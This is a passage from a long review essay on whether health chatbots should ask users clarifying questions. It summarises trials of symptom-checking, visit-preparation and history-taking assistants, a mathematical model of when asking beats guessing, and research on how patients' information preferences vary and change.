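The lessons were based on what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and May 2024, so their advice on what to avoid may already be too strict for newer models. That advice is also in some tension with the version of the three questions that Shepherd and colleagues used in the clinic, which encourages people to ask how likely each benefit and harm is "to happen to me". That is a sensible question for a doctor who has the patient's record, but asking ChatGPT comes close to seeking the personal advice that the animation discourages. To follow both, a person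 could ask the assistant for the figures for people in general and ask the doctor how those figures apply to them.

### Suggested questions in an assistant

Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that designers could display a rule like OARS beside the chat box, or build it into the assistant's instructions so that answers cover the rule's points whether or not the user asks. Building it in would help people who ignore optional guidance, but they warn that it could make users less involved in their decisions. Building it in seems clearly better for the minimum information a user needs to make a decision.

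Suggested questions are more useful for what comes after that minimum. The Italian trial is a reason to let users ask their own question first, but the small effect of the OARS rule suggests they also need some help with wording. If a woman types "is a mammogram worth it at 50", the assistant could answer her and then offer a few complete questions, such as "How many women in 1,000 have a false alarm?" and "How good is the evidence for this?" She would not have to know what an absolute effect is to ask for one, and she could still type any question the suggestions had missed. Neither Rebitschek's trial nor the Australian one tested fully worded suggestions like these. A trial of them should quiz users afterwards as well as score the answers.

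## Questions the assistant asks

Suggested questions can lead a user to ask for a fact they hadn't thought of. But the assistant learns nothing about the user from them, and the user may leave out an important detail, such as how suddenly a headache began, because it seems trivial. Doctors get these details by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final one. An assistant can take a history too, by asking clarifying questions. How much these questions could help depends on how well people do without them.

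### What people achieve with free-form chat

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

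When the researchers gave the models the full written cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose what to do about as well as the chatbot users and was better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34 of every 100 chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 48 of every 100 people in the control group did.

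### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers also checked whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversations. This shows how much went wrong before the model gave its suggestions and how much afterwards.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full case | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
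| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. All the participants had a written description of the case and didn't have to rely on memory, so it seems they didn't know which details mattered. Some also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

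The second drop was slightly larger, and clarifying questions would do less to reduce it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions. Even after asking good questions, an assistant has to make clear which possibility is the most serious and what the user should do about it.

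The models also made mistakes. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

### Whether newer models would do better

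The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable than the three they tested. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with members of the public using 2026 models. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the old models already named them almost perfectly when given the full case. A newer model could help more by noticing missing information and asking for it.

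Simulated patients cost less than human participants, but they are probably a poor test of whether an assistant asks for missing information, because a model playing a patient is likely to give a more complete account than a person would. Bean and colleagues had another model play each patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also did poorly on different cases than people did.

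Users can also volunteer misleading information. In a test described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care, when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6). A question about the symptoms themselves, such as "Can you bend your neck forward?", would give the assistant better evidence than a relative's opinion.

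Flashman (2026) responds to the Oxford trial in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* by asking whether Britain's health service should help patients learn to use these tools. The one-sentence OARS rule for asking about screening improved chatbots' answers only modestly, but a set of short videos did rather better in China.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people to use a health chatbot with or without first watching videos of up to 30 seconds on how to start, steer and end the conversation. Raters then scored each person's awareness of their health needs from the transcripts. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, and people aged 40 and over gained about twice as much as younger people. But because the videos taught people how to converse with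 the chatbot, someone could score higher by saying more, without knowing any more about their health.

### Google's Wayfinding AI

The alternative to teaching users is to have the assistant ask the questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google of the Wayfinding AI, an assistant designed to do this. In all four, people asked about their own health instead of acting out a case.

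The researchers first tested whether people would tolerate waiting for an answer. Ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of the assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked at least four questions before it answered. Eight people preferred the version that asked first. One participant said being asked for more information first made him more confident in the assistant, and another was relieved not to have to work out how much to tell it.

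In the next study, 11 people brought a wider range of questions, including how to treat conditions they knew they had. They compared a version that gave an answer along with its questions to an ordinary model that gave long answers. Six preferred the version with questions, three preferred the ordinary model and one had no preference. But only one of ten people directly answered any of the clarifying questions, whereas nearly everyone in the earlier study had. The assistant had put the questions at the end or in the middle of long replies, and people overlooked them or took them for rhetorical questions, though the same people said they liked long, comprehensive answers.

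The researchers then tried to give people both, with the clarifying questions in the main conversation and the assistant's best answer so far in a panel beside it. Twelve people compared this layout with one that had everything in a single column. Six preferred the panel, four preferred the single column and one had no preference. Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start, and some hadn't realized they could open it when it was hidden.

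In the last and largest study, 130 people used both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an ordinary chatbot based on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They spent at least three minutes with each on a question of their own, rated each, and then compared the two.

| Aspect | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
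| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Fit to the person's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Efficiency in getting useful information | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
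| Help in achieving the goal | Not reported | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | No clear preference |

People thought the Wayfinding AI understood them better and was more helpful, but they were no more inclined to use it next time. They may have felt that getting answers that fit them better was not worth the extra effort on every topic. The questions seem to suit some topics more than others. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary chatbot, but conversations on other topics were not longer with the Wayfinding AI.

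The two assistants also had different layouts, so Sayres and colleagues could not separate the effect of the questions from that of the side panel. They also did not check whether the answers were more accurate or whether users understood them better. They cite earlier research in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance, and other work in which models did much worse when they received information over several turns instead of all at once. Those results come from older models, but they are a reason to test the answers as well as users' opinions of the conversation.

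Most of the Wayfinding AI's questions were about the user's circumstances. For example, it asked someone with a puzzling test result, "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?" Sayres and colleagues note that human experts narrow a problem down in this way, but also ask about a person's wider goals and reframe questions that depend on a false assumption.

### Interviews that learn a person's preferences

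An assistant can also ask what a person wants. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation, in which a language model interviews a person and uses the answers to predict that person's judgments. They compared it with the usual approach, in which people write a prompt describing what they want.

Suppose a man writes that he likes articles about science and dislikes finance. He also enjoys reading about tennis but doesn't think to mention it. An interviewer that asks about his hobbies will find this out, and can then ask whether he likes other sports.

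The experiments involved 388 people and three tasks, with 19 to 31 people using each method on each task. In the first task, the model predicted which of 16 articles a person would want to read. In the second, it predicted whether they would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, such as when the thief is starving. In the third, it predicted which of 54 strings of text they would think looked like valid email addresses. This last task is closer to finding out what someone already believes than what they prefer, as when a clinician checks what a patient has heard about a treatment.

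Each person had up to five minutes, either to write a prompt or to answer questions from GPT-4. In some interviews GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, in some it asked yes-or-no questions, and in others it asked for a reaction to an invented example, such as an article. The person then judged all the test items, and the model estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each.

The researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it estimated an 80% chance that the man would like an article, it scored 0.8 if he did and 0.2 if he didn't. They measured how much this score improved after each minute, so a method that learned the same amount sooner did better overall.

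By this measure, open-ended interviews did better than written prompts on the articles and the email addresses, and equally well on the moral question. People may already have had fairly clear views on when stealing bread is acceptable, which would make those views easier to write down.

People generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, or about the same. Yes-or-no questions and invented examples took the least effort. The interviews also did not seem to change what people wanted, since those who had talked to the model and those who had written prompts gave similar answers to the test items.

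The advantage of interviews is less solid than the headline result suggests. On the score after the full five minutes alone, interviews were still generally ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin. Their scores seem to have risen quickly and then leveled off, so part of their advantage was speed. On the email task, open-ended interviews did not significantly improve on the model's guesses made with no information about the person. They may have beaten a written prompt there more because rules for email addresses are hard to write down than because the interviews were good.

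The researchers also found that the interviews needed some structure. In early tests, people talked freely with the model, and it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest reply and lost track of the task. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems. Newer models are better at staying on task, but a designer should still give the assistant a list of what it needs to find out.

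The interviews tested whether a model could learn about a person, but not whether the person learned anything from the model. Li and colleagues suggest medical decisions as a possible future use, where an assistant would have to both learn about the person and inform them.

### A structured chatbot before an appointment

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of structured questioning against ordinary chat in health. Google researchers randomly gave users of the company's health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit either a structured assistant or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same, so only the hidden instructions differed.

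The structured assistant worked from goals the user picked at the start, which is a simple way of asking about information preferences. It then asked about the visit and the user's symptoms and medical history. Next, it explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, gave general health information, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The other chatbot answered whatever the user asked and also kept a summary.

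The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 people, who answered surveys about 460 of the conversations. After using the structured assistant, 73.8% of people felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% after the ordinary chatbot. People who used the structured assistant were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%).

Three doctors who did not know the study's design reviewed 272 of the completed conversations. They rated 67.2% of the conversations with the structured assistant highly for comprehensiveness at every step, compared with 50.6% of those with the other assistant. Both assistants did well on safety, with no significant difference between them.

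However, the doctors rated the suggested questions as comprehensive about equally often in the two groups (89.0% and 88.5%), even though people who used the structured assistant were noticeably more confident about what to ask. The structured assistant's questions did fit the patient's situation better (98.9% compared with 92.3%), which may explain some of the extra confidence. Being led through a series of steps may also have reassured people.

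Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' ratings of a conversation and the doctors' ratings of it. A developer that relies on user ratings could therefore build an assistant that people like but that prepares them no better. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported seeing a clinician. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the other group had raised the topics they prepared, but the sample was far too small to reveal a modest difference.

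### A chatbot that takes a history for the doctor

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a referral report that gives the specialist the patient's answers. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third saw the specialist without using it.

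Patients who used PreA alone spent about three and a half minutes with it. Their consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it. They also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 versus 3.44 out of 5) and the doctor as more attentive. Help from staff made no significant difference, so patients seem to have managed the chatbot well on their own.

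The doctors saved time, but the patients did not. Patients who used PreA spent about 6.7 minutes in total with it and the doctor, more than two minutes longer than consultations without PreA. They may still have benefited, because they had longer to describe their problem than the doctor could have given them.

The specialists also rated PreA's reports much higher for coordinating care than the usual reports (3.69 compared with 1.73 out of 5). But the usual reports gave only the patient's age and sex, which makes the difference less impressive. Tao and colleagues did not compare PreA with a chatbot that waited for patients to ask their own questions, and they did not test what patients understood.

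### Using the record instead of asking

An assistant that already has a patient's record can skip some questions about circumstances. Hwang and Lee (2026) tested this in a pilot trial with 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. One group had a GPT-4o chatbot that used the patient's clinical data, a second had a chatbot with the same medical sources but no personal data, and a third had standard care. After four weeks, 42 patients, 14 in each group, rated from 1 to 5 how much information they still needed.

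For both medicines and diet, patients' need for information averaged 2.93 with the personalized chatbot and 3.86 with the general one. The difference was large (0.86 standard deviations), but the trial was so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.63. The personalized chatbot did not significantly reduce either need compared with standard care.

A lower score is also hard to interpret. A patient might report needing less information because the chatbot had answered his questions, because he wrongly thought he knew enough, or because he had lost interest. Hwang and Lee found that nine of the ten patients who had been on dialysis for one to three years engaged with the chatbots, compared with five of the 18 who had been on it for four years or more. The experienced patients may have already learned most of what they needed. An assistant could learn from a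 record how long someone has been on dialysis, but it would have to ask what they still want to know.

### What the studies measured

No published trial seems to have compared structured questions with free-form chat and then tested what people understood. The closest studies either tested knowledge or isolated the effect of the questions, but none did both.

*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* describes a pilot trial in which people used a chatbot about hereditary cancer or received enhanced usual care. Decisional conflict averaged 33.4 with the chatbot and 53.3 without it. However, the average gain on a ten-point knowledge test was 0.57 points with the chatbot and 0.36 without it. The trial was too small for either result to be conclusive.

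*ReLay* (2026) tested how well people understood health summaries when they only read them and when they could also discuss them with a chatbot. People understood more overall with the chatbot, but 13 did worse. One of them asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot emphasized that doctors recommend them for children over two. A test question was then about safety concerns in children under two, and the person chose the older age group. The chatbot had answered the person's question but drawn attention away from the more important fact. Clarifying questions could do the same if they lead the conversation into detail before the user has heard the main point.

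In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), students playing patients learned about hospital discharge instructions from a chatbot or a human. They understood the instructions better with the chatbot than with non-expert humans, and best with an expert. Only 13 students played patients, and the experiment did not vary how the chatbot asked questions.

Two much larger studies did vary the questioning. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom assistant, including some instructed to ask follow-up questions and one that let the user guide the conversation. Its main outcome was the accuracy of the assistant's list of possible diagnoses. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compared a structured symptom questionnaire with a conversational version across 116,890 uses. Users chose between the two, so any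 differences might reflect who chose each one. The researchers recorded what care people intended to seek but did not test their knowledge.

| Study | Comparison | Main outcomes | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Chatbot or people's usual sources | Conditions named, course of action chosen | Decisions |
| Li and colleagues on P&P Care | Chatbot with or without short lessons | Awareness of health needs, scored from transcripts | Quality of conversation |
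| Sayres and colleagues | Assistant that asks questions or ordinary chatbot | Ratings and preferences | Satisfaction |
| Li and colleagues on interviews | Interview by a model or written prompt | Accuracy of the model's predictions, effort | Predicted preferences |
| Tan and colleagues | Structured assistant or ordinary chatbot | Feeling prepared, doctors' ratings | Satisfaction and quality of conversation |
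| Tao and colleagues | History-taking chatbot or none | Length of visit, ease of communication | Efficiency and satisfaction |
| Hwang and Lee | Chatbot with personal data, without it, or standard care | Self-rated need for information | Felt understanding |
| *SymptomAI* | Follow-up questions or user-guided chat | Accuracy of the diagnoses | Quality of answers |
| *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* | Chatbot or enhanced usual care | Decisional conflict, knowledge test | Felt and measured understanding |
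| *ReLay* | Summary with or without a chatbot | Comprehension test | Measured understanding |

Some of these outcomes matter whether or not people learn anything. A man with a sudden, severe headache needs to go to hospital more than he needs to understand subarachnoid hemorrhage. But understanding is a large part of making an informed choice about a PSA test, and an assistant could ask a man six well-chosen questions and still leave him believing that a high result means he has cancer.

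Education researchers have already made a similar comparison. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) randomly assigned students who were writing essays to one of two chatbots. One analyzed the student's argument and chose critical questions to ask about it, while the other was a general tutor that responded to the essay and the conversation. Neither would write the essay for them. The researchers did not tell students about the comparison, so that expectations would be similar in both groups. Health researchers could take the same precaution, since people who know they have the assistant that asks questions may rate it higher for that reason.

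## When a question is worth the user's time

Each question an assistant asks takes the user's time, and the answer may hardly change what the assistant says next. When a man asks about the PSA test, an assistant could first ask whether he wants figures, technical terms, ranges, a recommendation and half a dozen other things, but he might well give up before the end. The assistant could instead guess what he wants. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this choice mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*.

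### A model of asking and guessing

In the model, a user has *n* yes-or-no preferences that their request doesn't mention. The assistant asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest. The user's utility, a score for how well the exchange served them, is:

*n* − *k* − the number guessed wrong

The assistant loses one point for each question it asks, the same as for a wrong guess. An assistant that asked about everything would get every preference right and still score 0. A question is therefore worth asking only if its answer helps the assistant guess the user's other preferences.

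Answers can help in this way because preferences tend to go together. The model has two groups of users with opposite preferences. One group might want details such as figures, ranges and technical terms, while the other wants none of them. Each of a user's preferences differs from their group's with probability *p*. The assistant knows *p* and the size of each group, but not which group the user belongs to.

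The figures below are calculations from this model for ten preferences, not measurements of real users. If the two groups are the same size, an assistant that asks nothing guesses about half of the preferences correctly, so it scores 5.

Suppose the assistant asks one question and guesses that the other nine preferences match the answer. If *p* is 0.1, a guess is right when both preferences match the group's (0.9 × 0.9) or both differ from it (0.1 × 0.1). This happens 82% of the time, so the score is 9 × 0.82, or 7.38. If *p* is 0.4, guesses are right only 52% of the time and the score is 4.68, which is worse than asking nothing. Asking one question improves the score only if *p* is below one in three.

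A second question would not help, even when *p* is 0.1. If the two answers agree, the assistant can be surer of the user's group, but if they conflict, it has to guess at random. These effects cancel out, so its guesses are still right 82% of the time. The second question leaves it only eight guesses, so the score falls to 6.56.

Whether a question is worth the user's time therefore depends heavily on how much the answer predicts about their other preferences, and for information preferences it may not predict much. In the survey of 2,008 American adults, liking caveats and liking definitive answers were only weakly correlated, so an assistant could infer little about one from the other.

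### Users with unusual preferences

Suppose instead that one group makes up 90% of users, and *p* is 0.1. That share is close to the 87% of patients who wanted all possible information in the UK cancer survey by Jenkins and colleagues. The table shows the average score under three policies.

| Policy | Majority users | Minority users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and guess the majority's tastes | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
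| Ask nothing and guess half each way | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask one question and match the rest to the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An assistant that maximizes the average will not ask the question. Out of 100 users who are asked, 90 lose 1.62 points each, about 146 in total, and ten gain 6.38 points each, about 64 in total. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the question was a nuisance, even though the users it helps gain much more individually than the others lose.

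The question makes the two groups equal, but it doesn't reduce the number of people the assistant serves badly. In each group, one person in ten gives an answer that is unusual for their group, so the assistant guesses the rest wrongly and scores about 0.9. With three questions and a majority vote, it would misjudge fewer than three people in 100, but the average score would drop to 6.14. How many questions to ask therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives to the people it serves worst.

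Park and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and subtracted 0.3 points for each question asked. Four questions gave the highest average score. As they gave more weight to the worst-off users, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. In the theoretical model, which subtracts a full point per question, the best number can rise at first but falls back to zero when that weight is extreme.

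The results for nine and ten questions are hard to reconcile with the method the paper describes. Everyone likes exactly two kinds of sushi, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "no" ten times would be wrong twice for each person, and everyone would score 8. If it asked all ten questions, everyone would score 7, so asking everything can't be the fairest policy. The test gives stronger evidence that a few questions can raise the average score than that fairness requires many questions.

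Doctors face a similar choice about prognosis. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* (van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch survey of 524 patients with cancers that typically leave people a year or less to live. Asked whether they wanted to know their chance of dying within a year, 31% preferred not to know, and they would be told against their wishes if doctors told everyone. Their doctors' guesses about who wanted to know were barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

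### What the model leaves out

Park and colleagues acknowledge that dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes is a great simplification, and that a real assistant will not know exactly how preferences are distributed. They also assume that every question takes the same effort for every user. But "Short or long?" takes a second to answer, while "How would you feel about living with incontinence?" could take an evening, and either is harder for someone who is ill or frightened.

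The model also treats every wrong guess as equally bad. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the stakes vary. Their assistant estimates how much each possible answer to a question would improve its decision, weights these improvements by how likely the answers are, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen probably doesn't take a blood thinner, but the assistant should ask because the combination can cause serious bleeding. It needn't ask whether they like bullet points, because a wrong guess would do little harm.

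In one experiment, Dong and colleagues scored a correct medical diagnosis ten times as high as a correct animal guess. Across all their tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when the penalty for each question was highest, it scored −0.96 in a test where asking nothing scored 0. The rule relies on the model's own probability estimates, so a wrongly confident assistant will underestimate the benefit of asking. Those estimates were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

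Users may also not have a preference to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people form their preferences as well as ask for them. In one of its examples, a user said they were flexible about most features of what they wanted, and GPT-5.2 treated this as a reason to stop asking. In another, an assistant asked 20 questions about what film a person wanted, but 14 only confirmed or probed requirements the person had already stated, so the person would have answered all 20 and benefited from about six.

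### Defaults, and answering first

A designer can also make questions easier to answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an assistant to offer fixed levels, such as detail from 1 (a brief overview) to 5 (very detailed). Users can then choose a number instead of describing the answer they want.

A visible default takes even less effort, because only the people it doesn't suit have to do anything. Suppose the assistant assumes the user shares the majority's tastes but says, "I've kept this short and left out the ranges. Switch to the detailed version?" In the example with a 90% majority, the majority still score 9. If every minority user switches and loses one point for doing so, they score 8, and the average rises to 8.9. Both groups do better than if the assistant asked everyone a question.

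This calculation assumes that people notice the offer and realize it applies to them. The genetics chatbot's users opened few of its optional topics, so some of the minority would probably keep a default that suits them badly. Park and colleagues rule out asking users directly which group they belong to, partly because the groups may have no clear name. A default works best for something people can judge at a glance, such as length.

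Data from other users can show a developer that a setting for detail is worth offering, but not which level a particular person wants. In a study described in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people compared personalized replies with ordinary ones. They often cared about the same broad features but had opposite preferences about them.

Defaults are riskier when they concern the decision itself. A pre-ticked box on an advance directive changed many seriously ill patients' recorded wishes, so an assistant shouldn't pre-select a treatment or how much weight to give survival.

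If an assistant answers first and asks afterwards, the user can ignore the question when the answer is good enough. People who tried Google's Wayfinding AI wanted to see an answer from the start, though they often overlooked questions in long replies. Li and colleagues cite research on web search in which people were most satisfied after answering a useful question, but rated searches with a poor question below searches with no question.

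An assistant should ask before it answers when reading the answer first could do harm, even though some people will find the question unnecessary. Someone with a sudden, severe headache may act on a reassuring answer and never read the question below it. A patient who would rather not know his chance of dying within a year can't forget the number once he has seen it.

### Asking once and remembering the answer

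When an assistant remembers an answer, one question can help in many conversations. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking a question deducts 0.15 points and the answer adds 0.05 to each task that uses it. An assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, because it would lose 0.10. Over four tasks the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the deduction, so asking once is worthwhile.

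They tested this with simulated users who needed help with travel, shopping and similar tasks. Asking about everything took 13.5 questions on average, and 73% of the preferences asked about never affected a task. After penalties, including one for the risk of disclosing personal information, it scored 4.92, compared with 6.29 for asking nothing. Choosing questions by their expected future use scored 6.76 and choosing them by the current task scored 6.66, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

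Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the preferences worth asking about over 20 tasks were not worth asking about for any single task. But an ideal policy that knew the future would have asked about fewer than half of this third, and never needed to ask before a preference first became relevant. An assistant can therefore skip a long questionnaire at setup and wait until a user first asks something that involves uncertain evidence before asking how they like to hear about it.

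All this depends on the assistant using what it has stored. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published MemPABench in *Why Bother Me Again?*. The benchmark tests how well assistants remember the way a person likes to be helped. Its 14 preferences include how much detail and uncertainty to give and whether to ask for missing information all at once, one item at a time or not at all. For each preference, each of the four simulated users has one setting for work and another for personal life, and five of these 28 settings change during 99 sessions.

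The simulated users never state their preferences, so the assistant has to learn them from how users react when it gets one wrong. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with four memory systems. One kept written notes that the model read in full, and the other three searched past material for relevant passages. The table gives averages across the four models.

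| What the model had to go on | Chose the right setting | Right for both work and personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Notes read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Passages found by search | 49.9% to 50.0% | 19.9% to 22.2% | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| The correct setting, supplied by the researchers | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

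Three of the four memory systems did hardly better than the 45.2% that choosing at random would give in the first column of results. The searches tended to find the topics of earlier conversations rather than how the user had wanted them to go. In one case, a system found an old reminder that the assistant had sent without being asked, but not the user's complaint about it. In a sample of cases, the passages contained a usable preference only 7 times in 334, compared with 60 times in 111 for the notes.

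The notes had a different weakness, which was that the assistant could record a preference for one setting as a general rule. One user asked it to handle personal tasks one at a time, and it did the same at work, where the user wanted everything together. This is why the assistant did worse with notes than with no memory when preferences differed between the two settings.

The models also didn't always follow a preference they had been given. They tended to write too much and ask too few questions. Five settings were especially hard for them to follow, including short answers, hidden reasoning and asking for one missing fact at a time. Even when the researchers supplied one of these settings and the model selected it, an AI judge found that the reply followed it well in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other settings.

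Four simulated people can't show how often this happens to real users, who can also say outright what they want. But the near-perfect scores in the last row suggest that the assistant could fix the problem by asking once, saving the answer as a setting the user can see and edit, and giving it to the model every time instead of relying on a search to find it.

### Preferences that change with the topic or after bad news

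A saved preference is useful only while it still applies. In Wang and colleagues' example, the preference must be used three times to save as much time as the question took, so asking wastes time if the preference changes after two uses.

Some preferences depend on the subject. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalized answers, defines a user's preferences separately for each problem, because someone may want technical language about one subject and plain language about another. In MemPABench, about a third of the preferences differed between work and personal life. An assistant should therefore save the topic along with the user's answer.

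Preferences can also change during an illness. *Information needs of patients with lung cancer from diagnosis until first treatment* reports that patients' average need for information fell from 3.72 to 2.03 on a five-point scale over that period, although their need for information about the disease itself stayed fairly high. In *Information preferences of patients with chronic blood cancer*, one patient described looking things up, finding something they didn't want to know, and putting the research aside for perhaps a year.

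After bad news, some patients want to know less, while others still want full information. In the Dutch survey, 29% of patients on their first course of drug treatment preferred not to know their one-year risk, compared with 44% of those on their third or later course. These were different patients, so the figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. Hoff, Tidefelt and colleagues (*In the shadow of bad news*, 2007) repeatedly interviewed 12 Swedish patients with blood or lung cancer. Most wanted full information throughout, even when it was bad. One patient moved toward denial as her health declined. Another did so after learning how close she had come to dying, but had changed back by the next interview.

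The evidence of change is stronger for decisions about care. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once, and studies that asked more often found more change. Shifts in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis all contributed. These preferences concerned treatment and place of death, and wishes about information may change less.

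*Patient Preferences in Metastatic Breast Cancer Care* describes research in which patients and clinicians favored discussing preferences openly and repeatedly. An assistant can't do this before every answer without becoming tiresome, but it can date each saved preference and check it with the user when their situation changes. It should ask only about changes the user has mentioned, because a question prompted by an uploaded file could reveal bad news. If a woman writes that her cancer has come back, the assistant can safely ask, "You used to want all the figures. Is that still how you'd like me to explain things?"

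## Whether the clinical evidence carries over to assistants

Without a trial that compares structured questions with free-form chat and tests understanding, the case for an assistant that asks questions depends on an argument from the clinical evidence:

1. Structured help improves people's understanding of medical decisions.
2. Part of the improvement comes from asking people questions, not only from giving them better facts.
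3. People differ in what they need and want to know, and a typed question often doesn't show how.
4. Asking people reveals these differences.
5. An assistant can act on the answers and still leave people able to decide for themselves.
6. An assistant's position is similar enough to that of a clinician or a decision aid for the results to apply to it.

If all six premises are true, an assistant that asks planned questions should leave its users better informed than one that waits for prompts. The argument is weakest at premises 2 and 6.

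### How much of the gain comes from questions

Decision aids raise knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Koliou and colleagues cite a review of 58 trials with 14,981 people considering planned operations, in which decision support also improved knowledge, as well as preparation and the quality of decisions. In another surgical review, 21 of 30 studies found better comprehension soon afterwards.

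The main objection to premise 1 is that the quizzes mostly test what the aids contain. But aids also make people better at judging the chances of each outcome, which is useful however they learned to do it. The premise is probably true if "understanding" means knowing the main facts.

It is much less clear that questions about values produce any of this gain. Compared with usual care, whole decision aids lead about 19 more people in 100 to make an informed choice that matches their values. The values exercise alone prevents a mismatch in only about 4 in 100. The two figures measure different things, but an assistant already supplies facts, so the smaller one is the better guide to what such questions would add.

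A defender of premise 2 can reply that these trials left out the questions an assistant most needs to ask, because researchers establish people's circumstances before giving them an aid. Everyone in the lung nodule trial had a nodule, for example, so nobody received an aid for the wrong condition. An assistant's users haven't been screened this way, so it may need to ask about age or symptoms to know which facts are correct. This is a good reason to ask about circumstances, but not to ask how much detail someone wants, because researchers have hardly tested whether that question improves understanding.

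### What people volunteer, and what they say when asked

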